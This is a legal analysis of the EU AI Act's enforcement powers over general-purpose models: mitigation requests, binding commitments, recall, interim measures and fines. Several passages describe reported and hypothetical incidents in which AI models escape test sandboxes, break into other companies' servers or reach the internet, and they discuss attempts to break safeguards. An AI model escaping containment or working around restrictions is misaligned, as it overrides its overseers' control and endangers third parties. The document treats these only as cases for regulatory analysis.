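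To make a request, the Commission needs a concern, but it does not have to prove that harm will follow or that the provider has breached a duty. A provider that meets all its duties could still receive a request if testing reveals a risk nobody had foreseen. The Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 82, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a national authority that finds a compliant system dangerous "shall require" the company to remove the risk. For models, the Commission "may" act but is not required to.

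The Act does not say what makes a concern serious. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so both should count. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps somebody start an epidemic is serious, but a trivial harm is not, even if it is almost certain. The Act's definition of a serious incident is a rough guide to severity. It includes deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

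The concern must be **substantiated**, meaning that it must rest on evidence. This is a stricter test than the one for a qualified alert, for which the scientific panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. A court might take an approach similar to that in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed. The judges held that the EU cannot restrict a product because of a purely hypothetical risk, but need not wait until the danger is fully proven. For a model, the Commission would want repeated runs, a record of the test conditions and a check for faults in the set-up. A provider's lawyers would look for faults like the router error in AISI's cyberattack test.

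Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) consider three readings of "specific" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. If the word referred to a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, almost nothing would qualify, because older models pose some risk in every category. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

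On that reading, the Commission cannot use point (b) against even a grave harm if older models cause it just as readily. Hacker and colleagues consider this a flaw in the Act and say it may exclude harms such as large-scale discrimination and invented facts. A provider could also argue that attackers can already get the same help from an older model that is free to download.

The Act does not define "Union level". The phrase most plausibly means that the risk must concern the EU as a whole, not just one customer or town. A model on sale throughout the EU will usually meet this condition, and a worldwide risk counts because it includes the EU. The condition is harder to apply after an incident whose victims were all outside Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents affected the EU.

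### Three test cases

Suppose the AI Office builds its own version of AISI's test and gets a similar result. With safeguards off, the newest model breaks into a protected network in every run, while an older one always fails. This raises a serious concern, because hospitals and power companies also depend on networks. The repeated runs help substantiate the concern, and the older model's failures suggest that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. But the AI Office would also need to show that the model succeeds with its safeguards on, or that testers can break them. If the provider has published the weights or secures them poorly, the result with safeguards off may be enough.

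The case is harder when a model has the same ability but its safeguards hold throughout the evaluation. Hacker and colleagues argue that a highly capable model with "near-perfect guardrails" might not present a systemic risk. Testing can only partly support that conclusion. If 1,000 independent attempts to break the safeguards all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts, and attackers can copy any method that works. But if this uncertainty were enough to meet the threshold, every highly capable model would meet it and "substantiated" would mean nothing. The Commission should need more definite evidence, such as a known weak point in the safeguards or poor protection of the weights.

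A single serious incident cannot meet the threshold without an evaluation. Suppose a model on the EU market escapes from a test and enters another company's servers. The incident shows that harm is possible, but it may not show whether the cause was, for example, a badly configured firewall or the model's tendency to work around restrictions. The AI Office could recreate the conditions in an isolated environment. If the model broke out in 6 of 20 runs, the concern would be substantiated, and the same tendency could appear in every product built on the model. If it never broke out, the remaining concern would be how carefully the provider runs its tests, which is a matter for Article 55 and is not covered by point (a).

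### What mitigation could consist of

The Act does not list possible mitigation measures. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify what they could require, and suggested restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

The right measure depends on the cause of the risk. If customers can get a model to help with cyberattacks, the Commission could ask for stronger filters, or for identity checks before anyone uses the model's most powerful hacking functions. If a model escapes during tests, the Commission could ask the provider to disconnect the test network from the internet and have a person ready to stop each run. These steps would burden the provider much less than removing web access from every customer's product, so they would be easier to defend as proportionate.

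Some measures would only require companies to do what they have already promised. Soares notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories of the Code of Practice, have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Neither company could easily argue that a request to take these steps is excessive.

Pandit also warned that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one. The Commission could try to prevent this by addressing its request to the company's practices, such as how it isolates all its cyber tests. The wording leaves room for this, because point (b) refers to "mitigation measures" in general, while point (c) refers to "the model". But the evidence would come from an evaluation of one model, and the provider could object that it proves nothing about the next. That objection is weak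 if the next model is a light update of the first, but much stronger if it had its own pre-training run.

### Does a "request" bind the provider?

Articles 91 and 92 state that the provider "shall supply the information requested", but Article 93 has no equivalent sentence for requested measures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the Act does not expressly oblige providers to comply with such a request, and derives the obligation from their general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3).

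Even without that argument, a request under Article 93 is in effect an order, because Article 101(1)(c) allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with a requested measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* treats such a failure as an infringement of the provider's obligations.

The Commission cannot carry out the measure itself. If a provider refuses to install a filter, for example, officials can at most seek a fine under point (b). A very rich company might decide to pay, but it would then risk losing access to the EU market under point (c).

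Because a request has legal consequences, the provider should be able to challenge it in the EU courts, just as it can challenge a decision on access to a model. Under the product-safety rules that Article 94 of the Act incorporates, the Commission must also give exact reasons and normally hear the provider first. Those rules fit a mitigation request much better than a request for information. The Commission should also label the request clearly, given that it titled its first demands for information "Simple request for information".

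### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

A provider can avoid a formal request by offering to reduce the risk itself. Article 93(2) and (3) set out the procedure:

1. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. This is separate from the dialogue that may come before an evaluation.
2. During the dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments to implement mitigation measures against a systemic risk at Union level. Other providers cannot use this procedure, and it does not cover matters such as copyright.
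3. The Commission decides whether to accept. If it does, it adopts a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action".

Article 93(3) does not require an evaluation or a "serious and substantiated concern", so the Commission could obtain binding commitments within weeks of an incident, including commitments to improve cybersecurity that it could not order under point (a). But the provider has to be willing, and it has less reason to offer much if the Commission has not yet gathered the evidence for a formal request.

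Christoph compares this procedure to commitments in EU competition law, where a company under investigation offers to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. The competition rules, in Regulation 1/2003, are more detailed.

| | AI Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Structured dialogue | Commission's preliminary assessment of its concerns |
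| Comments from outsiders | Not required | At least one month |
| Finding of infringement | None | None |
| Fine for breaking commitments | No express ground | Up to 10% of annual turnover |
| Reopening after a breach | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's lack of an express ground for fining a provider that breaks a binding commitment is a weakness. In 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer millions of Windows users a choice of web browser, as it had committed to do in 2009. Article 101(1)(c) of the AI Act penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but providers offer commitments voluntarily. The procedural regulation also mentions requested measures and binding commitments separately. The Commission could argue that breaking a binding commitment infringes a "relevant provision" of the Act, or it could reopen the original case and prove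 a breach of Article 55. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments into account when setting a fine, but does not specify how.

The main argument for commitments is that they are faster than litigation. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in 2010, imposed a fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. An AI company may replace its best model several times a year, so a fix agreed in a month could protect more people than a judgment a decade later. Christoph thinks commitments could produce substantive results without years of litigation if the AI Office uses them early and transparently.

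But negotiations can waste time. In the shopping case, the Commission discussed several sets of commitments with Google in 2013 and 2014 before giving up. Article 93 sets no deadline for a structured dialogue. A settlement also leaves the law unclear. If the Commission never finds an infringement, other providers do not learn what "adequate" cybersecurity means, and no court gets to decide. Article 93 also doesn't require the Commission to publish the commitments, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the company keeps them.

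Christoph also warns that providers will doubt the AI Office's willingness to confront them if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances. A promise to "strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse" would be almost impossible to enforce. The Commission could instead insist that the provider block at least 99% of an agreed set of attacks, pay an outside tester to repeat the test every month with new attacks, and report any failure within three days. The commitment should also cover later models, or it may lapse when the provider releases its next one.

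## Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

If mitigation fails, or a provider refuses it, the Commission can request under Article 93(1)(c) that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". How far such a request keeps the model from European users depends mainly on who holds a copy.

### What the three acts mean

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, and it does not define restriction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, withdrawal is a step meant to stop a system already in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

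These definitions need little change to fit models. "Making available on the market" already covers models as well as systems. The main difference is that a model's customers are often companies that build products on it, and the definition of recall does not mention them. For a model, the three acts most plausibly mean the following:

- **Restriction** limits supply. The provider might have to remove one function, stop offering one version or exclude one group of customers.
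- **Withdrawal** ends supply to anybody who does not yet have the model.
- **Recall** also covers those who already have it. The provider must try to get the copies back or disable them.

A court would probably apply the AI Act's definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall", which are written for AI systems, to models as well, even if a provider objected that it cannot be penalised for failing to do something the law never defined. The legislators included restricting, withdrawing and recalling models in Article 93, and EU product law uses "withdrawal" and "recall" in nearly the same senses for ordinary goods.

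Restriction and withdrawal apply only to the EU market, because the Act defines "making available" as supply on that market. A withdrawn model can stay on sale in the United States, where an attacker could still use it against a hospital in Paris. These measures are therefore less effective at protecting Europeans from people using the model abroad than at protecting its users in Europe.

### A power without a written threshold

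The Commission must evaluate a model before it can order mitigation under point (b). Point (c) contains the Act's most severe measures but sets the fewest written conditions. It requires no prior evaluation and covers every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk.

The rules for high-risk AI systems are more gradual. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, a national authority that finds a formal fault, such as missing documentation, must first give the provider time to correct it. The authority restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system only if the fault persists.

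For models, the limit comes from the opening words of Article 93, "where necessary and appropriate", and from the principle of proportionality. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice held that a measure must be suitable for its aim, that the authority must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures, and that the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Before recalling a model, the Commission would therefore have to explain why a better filter or a narrower restriction would not be enough.

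Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says point (c) is for "serious cases". Article 93 does not use that phrase, but proportionality places a similar limit on recalls. A mild restriction, such as a two-week delay to one new function, would need much less justification.

Restricting sales of a model might be necessary even if its abilities pose no danger. For example, the provider might refuse to publish a summary of its training content, ignore a request under point (a) and treat the fine as a business cost.

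The Commission could also use point (c) against breaches of Article 55, which it cannot correct under point (a). If a provider protects its model's weights badly, the Commission could argue that it has no milder order available until it has evaluated the model. The provider would reply that a short evaluation, followed by a mitigation request, would harm it far less than losing the EU market. The provider should win that argument unless the Commission can show that it could not wait for an evaluation.

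### A model that runs only on the provider's computers

A provider can quickly switch off a model that customers reach only through its API. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for "national security" reasons, and Anthropic cut access. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, described the order as allowing only Americans to use the models, which locked Europeans out. The Commission could similarly cut off access in the EU by requiring the provider to reject requests from European accounts.

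Withdrawal and recall are almost the same for a model that customers use without having a copy. Customers have nothing to return, and each answer they receive is arguably a new act of supply. The Commission would need to specify whether the provider must refuse only new customers or stop serving existing ones too.

Once the provider complies, ordinary use in the EU ends, although some people will keep using the model by hiding their location. The provider cannot undo what the model has already produced. If a criminal used the model to write an attack program, that program still works. Competitors may also have trained their own models on its answers.

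The provider loses its European sales, and its customers lose the service. A mistaken order is easier to reverse here than in the other cases because the provider can switch the model back on, but some customers will have moved to a competitor by then.

### A model inside other companies' products

Suppose 2,000 European companies have built products on one model, including software that writes up doctors' notes and a tool that checks building plans. The Commission can address its request only to the model's provider. Products that depend on the provider's API stop working when the provider shuts off access, unless their makers can switch to another model.

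Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises developers to write their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting instead of rebuilding the product. Cornelißen also suggests that project managers list the model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and rehearse a move to a second supplier. This is sensible advice for a tool that summarises emails, but a company that has spent a year tuning and testing a medical product on one model can't switch so easily.

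Some of the 2,000 companies may run licensed copies on their own machines. The provider would then have to end the licences and demand deletion under its contracts, and it might be unable to check whether a customer had complied. Point (c) covers the model but not the products that contain it, so if a company kept selling its product with an old copy inside, a national authority would usually have to deal with that product under the rules for AI systems.

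Most of the cost of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model falls on customer companies that did nothing wrong. Article 93 gives them no right to comment before the Commission acts. They can challenge the Commission's request in the EU courts only if it concerns them directly and individually, which is hard for one customer among 2,000 to show. The EU pays compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so if the request is lawful, these companies get only whatever refund their contracts provide.

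A court reviewing proportionality should count these losses as well as the provider's. That favours a gradual measure, such as one that requires the provider to refuse new customers immediately but gives existing ones 90 days to move. But the longer the Commission lets existing products run, the harder it is to argue that the model is too dangerous to sell.

### A model whose weights anyone can download

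When a provider has published a model's weights, withdrawal stops only the provider's own distribution. The provider can delete the files from its website and ask hosting platforms to remove their copies, but it cannot switch off the model on other people's computers because the model runs there without contacting the provider.

If 50,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99% of them deleted the files on request, 500 people would still have copies, and any of them could upload the model again. Those 500 would include anyone planning to misuse the model. Some users may also have compressed the weights or trained them further and published the result under a new name.

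The licence may also prevent the provider from demanding deletion. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants an irrevocable right to use and share the model as long as the user follows its terms. The provider cannot then cancel the licence on the grounds that the Commission has requested a recall. Article 93 does not bind people who downloaded the model either, though a company that modifies it heavily and offers the result may itself become a provider.

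CCIA Europe argues that measures to take a model off the market could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. This is true if recall means recovering every copy, but the Act's definition covers measures "aiming" to achieve the return or disabling of a system. On that wording, a provider complies by making every reasonable effort, even if copies remain in use. Because a fine requires intention or negligence, the Commission could fine a provider for leaving the files on its own page, but not for failing to retrieve a copy someone else has downloaded.

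Recalling published weights has little direct cost for the provider, especially if it gave the model away. Businesses that obey the request lose a tool they may have chosen because nobody could take it away from them. If the model is dangerous, the public remains at risk. The Commission can therefore do far more by delaying the release of weights than by ordering a recall afterwards.

### A near-identical replacement

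Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that restricting market access is among the strongest tools in the Act, but his warning about providers switching to another model applies here too. For example, the Commission could have a model withdrawn in March, and the provider could offer the same model in April with two weeks of extra training and a new name.

Under the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, the April version is still the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run, so selling it would breach the request. The request could expressly cover every version the provider derives from that run, to avoid a dispute.

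Houthoff's *A rare show of force* describes a similar example in competition law. Meta had excluded rival AI assistants and then readmitted them for a fee, which the Commission concluded was equivalent in effect to the original ban. A provider facing a fine under the AI Act would object that "the model" in Article 93 means a particular model, not anything with the same effect, but that objection would fail if the models differed only in name.

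A replacement with its own pre-training run would probably count as a new model, even if the provider used the same data and methods and the replacement had the same dangerous ability. The Commission would then have to make a second request and gather evidence about the new model. It could repeat its earlier tests, and it should have some warning, because the provider must notify it of a new systemic-risk model. But if the Commission took six months over each model, a provider that released several a year could release a new one before the Commission had finished with the last.

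A provider might retire the model before the Commission acts. That leaves nothing to withdraw, but until the five-year limitation period ends, the Commission can still fine the provider for breaches.

### Stopping a model before proceedings begin

The Commission can act faster through interim measures under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, because they require only a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures expressly include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

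This would be most valuable shortly before a provider publishes a model's weights. Suppose a provider plans to upload them on Monday. On Friday, an employee tells the AI Office that the model gave detailed help with a biological weapon in internal tests, and that the provider never notified the Commission of the model. Failing to notify probably infringes Article 52, which can apply before release. An order to postpone the upload would protect the public better than a recall a week later.

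Without such a clear breach, it is harder for the Commission to issue an order before a model's release. The Commission would have to find that the provider had probably infringed Article 55, and it is unclear whether that article applies to a model that nobody has yet offered in the EU.

Uuk supported the clause because failures in a model can quickly spread to the companies and people that use it. He asked the Commission to confirm that the clause also covers models already on sale. The final text does not say so expressly, but "making available" includes later supplies as well as the first, so the clause should cover them.

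Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures after it opens proceedings for a fine. He called limiting them to the period before proceedings "arbitrary". The Commission kept the limit, so, oddly, officials who are quick to open a case lose this power just as the investigation begins. They could still use point (c). The clause sets no time limit on a measure and leaves unclear whether it ends when proceedings open.

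The conditions are looser than in competition law, where the Commission must show a risk of serious and irreparable harm and set a fixed period for the measure. The competition procedure is also longer. Jones Day's *European Commission Revives "Interim Measures" in Antitrust Investigations* (2019) explains that the company receives the Commission's objections, sees the file, and can reply in writing and at a hearing. The Commission must then consult a committee of national authorities.

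Article 5(3) mentions none of these steps, but model providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, as the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* confirms. The Commission must therefore normally hear a provider before acting. In an urgent case it may act at once, but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. These rights weaken CCIA Europe's complaint that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. CCIA Europe also asked that the Commission be required to have evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. That would have added a real limit, but the final text does not include it.

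A provider can also ask the EU courts to suspend an interim measure. Jones Day notes that a court did this in the *IMS Health* competition case. The provider must comply until a court intervenes.

### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act. The Commission adopted the procedural regulation as an implementing act, which can only carry out the law it is based on. In a 2014 case about the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to that law but may not amend or supplement it, even on minor points.

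The first objection to Article 5(3) is that the regulation's two legal bases do not seem to cover it. Article 101(6) of the Act requires the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that keeps a model off the market is hardly a procedural safeguard for its provider, and Article 5(3) applies only before such proceedings open. The other legal basis, Article 92(6), concerns evaluations.

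Other EU laws support the objection. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, the legislators themselves gave the Commission the power to order interim measures. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation provide such powers only for AI systems. In 2012, the Court annulled rules on sea-border patrols because the Council had used an implementing measure to give border guards powers that could seriously interfere with people's rights. The Court held that only the legislature could grant such powers. A provider would make the same argument against an order barring its product from the EU market of some 450 million people.

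The Commission's best reply is that the Act already gives it the power, because point (c) allows it to restrict or withdraw a model without proving any infringement. On this view, Article 5(3) only regulates the urgent, temporary use of an existing power, and adds conditions that point (c) lacks.

The Commission can also cite *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its final decision might otherwise come too late to have any effect. Legislators did not add the power to the competition rules until 2003.

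The Court limited *Camera Care* in *Ford* (1984), when it annulled an interim order to supply right-hand-drive cars because the order went beyond what the Commission could require in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine, so an interim sales ban would exceed anything the final decision could impose. Such a ban could, however, be a provisional form of withdrawal under point (c).

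On the text alone, the providers have the better argument, because the legal basis does not match the power. A court might still uphold an order by treating it as an urgent request under Article 93. It could uphold a temporary halt to sales this way, since that resembles restriction or withdrawal, but not a measure that Article 93 does not allow. The same reasoning affects penalties, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93" and does not mention interim measures.

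The Commission could reduce the risk by citing both provisions in the same decision and meeting the conditions of each. The time limit for challenging the regulation directly ran out in October 2026, but a provider that receives an interim order can still argue in court that the clause the order is based on is invalid.

### The Commission's warning of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that providers should "get their house in order". He added that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who relays these remarks from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

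Regnier listed the available powers but did not announce a measure against any company or model. Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) nevertheless presented the warning as a threat of bans. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although a model must be on the EU market to be withdrawn from it.

There is no public sign that the Commission has since used point (c) or ordered interim measures. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was still investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers would quickly notice if a major model disappeared from Europe, but a narrow restriction, such as removing one function for EU users, could go unnoticed because Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its requests.

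## Fines, and the provider's rights before one is imposed

Most of the Commission's other powers over models depend on the threat of a fine. Officials cannot search a provider's offices or install a safety filter themselves, so a provider that refuses to cooperate mainly risks a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act sets out when the Commission can impose one and how large it can be. The procedural regulation sets out how the provider can defend itself before the Commission decides.

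### The four grounds

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101(1), the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently:

1. infringed "the relevant provisions" of the AI Act
2. failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
3. failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
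4. failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Act does not define "the relevant provisions", but they clearly include Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute thinks they probably also include Articles 52, 53(3) and 54, which would let the Commission fine a company for failing to notify a systemic-risk model or to appoint a representative in the EU. This reading is persuasive, because otherwise a provider could ignore those duties without risking a fine.

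The other three grounds concern obstruction, so the Commission can fine a company for refusing to let officials test its model even if the model is safe. Article 101 covers only providers, so the Commission cannot use it against an executive, an authorised representative or the cloud company that hosts a model.

### Intention or negligence

The Commission must show that the provider was at fault. The AI Act does not define negligence, but the EU courts have defined it for other fines. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. The authority imposing the fine does not have to identify the employee responsible or prove that management knew.

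Legal advice is a weak defence against a fine. In *Schenker* (2013), a group of freight companies had relied on a law firm's opinion that their price agreement was lawful. The Court held that they could still be fined.

When a model does something that nobody told it to do, the Commission has to prove that the company was at fault, regardless of the model's goal. If a model escaped from a test, officials would need to show that a careful developer would have foreseen the risk or limited the damage. This has been easier to show since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents of 2026, because few developers could now claim to be surprised that a model in a cyberattack test might reach the open internet.

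### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which can be a large share of a small company's turnover.

| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
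| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

Article 99 covers the penalties that member states impose for other breaches of the Act. It caps fines for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, at the lower of the two amounts, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small provider has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

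Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for all four grounds. Some commentary, such as Christoph's, wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access for an evaluation. Those figures match the ones in Article 99 for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that assess high-risk systems. For a provider with a turnover of €300 billion, the lower percentage would understate the maximum fine for refusing access by €6 billion.

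The "preceding" year is probably the one before the Commission's decision, as in competition law, so the maximum fine for a fast-growing company rises during the investigation. If turnover grows from €10 billion to €30 billion during a two-year case, the maximum rises from €300 million to €900 million.

It is less clear whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers", while Article 99 refers to that of an "undertaking", a term that in competition law covers a whole corporate group. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice gave "undertaking" the same meaning for data protection fines. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €2 billion develops and sells a model, and its group has a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine could be €60 million or €9 billion.

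The Commission would argue that a fine has to be dissuasive, and that a group should not be able to reduce its possible fine by putting its model in a small subsidiary. The subsidiary could reply that the legislators used "undertaking" elsewhere in the Act but not in this provision. Christoph's calculation that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes that the whole group's turnover counts.

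### What raises or lowers the amount

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation gives a formula for applying these factors. In competition cases, under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission starts with up to 30% of the annual sales that the infringement affected and multiplies this by the number of years it lasted. That method would work badly for a model that the company uses only internally, because such a model has no sales.

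Two hypothetical providers each have a turnover of €20 billion, so each faces a maximum fine of €600 million. One reports a serious incident three weeks late because two departments each thought the other had reported it. The other leaves its model's weights poorly protected for 14 months after its own testers warned that an intruder could copy them. The second breach should lead to a far larger fine because it lasted much longer, exposed the public to much greater harm, and was known to the company. Nobody can reliably predict the amount, however, because there is no earlier decision to compare it with.

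When setting a fine, the Commission must also take account of binding commitments under Article 93(3) and commitments in codes of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should reduce the fine. In its 2025 guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, the Commission wrote that it may "favourably take into account commitments made in the Code of Practice".

This argument helps a signatory that followed the Code carefully but still fell short of the Act. It is much weaker for a company that signed the Code and then ignored it. The signature would help prove negligence by showing that the company knew what officials expected.

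Uncertainty about the law can also reduce a fine. In 2014, the Commission found that Motorola had broken competition law by seeking a court ban on Apple products over an essential patent. It imposed no fine because the EU courts had not yet ruled on the issue and national courts had disagreed. A provider could ask for the same treatment in the first case about an unreleased model.

### From opening a case to the provider's reply

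The Commission starts by opening proceedings under Article 5 of the procedural regulation. It does not need a minimum amount of evidence to do so, and it can use its powers to request information, access or measures before proceedings open. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

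If the Commission still thinks a fine may be justified after investigating, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. These correspond to the statement of objections in competition law, which sets out the facts and the alleged breaches. Because the provider has a right to be heard, the Commission should not be able to fine it for a breach that the findings left out. If the Commission discovers another breach later, it would have to send further findings.

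The European Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to its findings. The period starts on the first working day after the findings arrive, and under the EU's general rules on time limits it includes weekends. If the findings arrive on Friday 8 January 2027, the count starts on Monday 11 January. The twenty-first day is Sunday 31 January, so the earliest deadline is Monday 1 February. The provider can ask for an extension, but the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

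The reply may be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 35,000 to 40,000 words of English. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A provider could therefore attach its test results, but not further legal argument. The reply must be in an official EU language, and the provider must translate any supporting document written in another language, such as Chinese.

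Competition law is more generous to companies, giving them at least four weeks to reply and letting them request an oral hearing, which the procedural regulation does not. In a technical case, a hearing would let the provider's engineers explain directly why they think a test was flawed.

The provider's reply must also be "correct, complete and not misleading". A false statement in it might lead to a further fine under Article 101(1)(b). Completeness is harder to demand from a defendant, because defence lawyers do not usually volunteer the facts that most damage their client's case. The right against self-incrimination should prevent the Commission from treating every omission as an offence.

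### Seeing the evidence

The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings, so its lawyers may have to read the file and write the reply within the same three weeks. Articles 8 and 9 of the procedural regulation divide access between the company and its outside advisers:

- **The company** receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out.
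- **Named outside advisers** can normally read all the accessible documents in the file without redactions. They can be lawyers, economists or technical experts. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance, and they must not be its employees.

The advisers may not tell the company what they have read. If they find a document that the company needs to see, they have one week from getting access to ask for a redacted version. The Commission grants this only exceptionally, when the document is indispensable to the defence. It can also withhold a document from the advisers if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

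In a case about a break-in, the file might contain server logs from the company whose systems the model entered. The provider's engineers would know best whether the logs show the model's actions, but they might see only a redacted copy. An outside expert could read the originals but not ask the engineers about the details. Few independent people understand the most advanced models, so finding a suitable expert within days could be difficult.

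The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel. A provider might therefore never see how the panel's members debated a qualified alert about its model. The Commission can still disclose these documents if it needs them to prove the infringement.

The EU courts can annul a fine if the Commission mishandles the case file. In *Solvay* (2011), a case about the soda ash market, the Commission had lost several folders of documents. The Court of Justice annulled the company's fines because it could not rule out that the missing documents would have helped the defence.

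### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, that provider can comment before the Commission closes it. The procedural regulation sets no deadline for closing a case, though EU law generally requires authorities to act within a reasonable time.

Article 6 of the procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if requested measures do not work, the provider breaks its binding commitments, or the closing decision relied on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can also reopen a case if the systemic risks from the model change significantly. That could happen when users discover a new way around the model's safeguards, even if the provider has done nothing new.

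The word "including" before these reasons means the list is not exhaustive. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people from a second trial for the same offence, but only after a final acquittal or conviction. A provider might invoke this protection if the Commission reopened its case, but a decision that the Commission can reopen may not qualify as final.

### Going to court

The provider has two months and ten days to challenge a fine before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101(5), the judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can reassess the amount themselves and cancel, reduce or increase it.

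The EU court rarely increases a fine on appeal, but a company that appeals takes that risk. In 2007, the court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF for its part in a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The court can replace the Commission's decision with its own only for fines. If a provider challenges an order to give access to its model or to withdraw the model, the judges can annul the order but cannot write a different one.

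A court challenge does not suspend the duty to pay. In competition cases, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of immediate payment. Once the fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and any step to enforce payment restarts that period.

The EU treaties make the decision enforceable through national courts in the member states. This works well against a company with European offices and bank accounts. Collecting from a provider with no assets in the EU would be harder, because courts elsewhere often refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

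### How long the Commission has

Article 10 of the procedural regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start when it stops. The period restarts with each investigative step, including a request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings. The Commission loses the power to fine after ten years at the latest, not counting any time during which a court is reviewing its decision.

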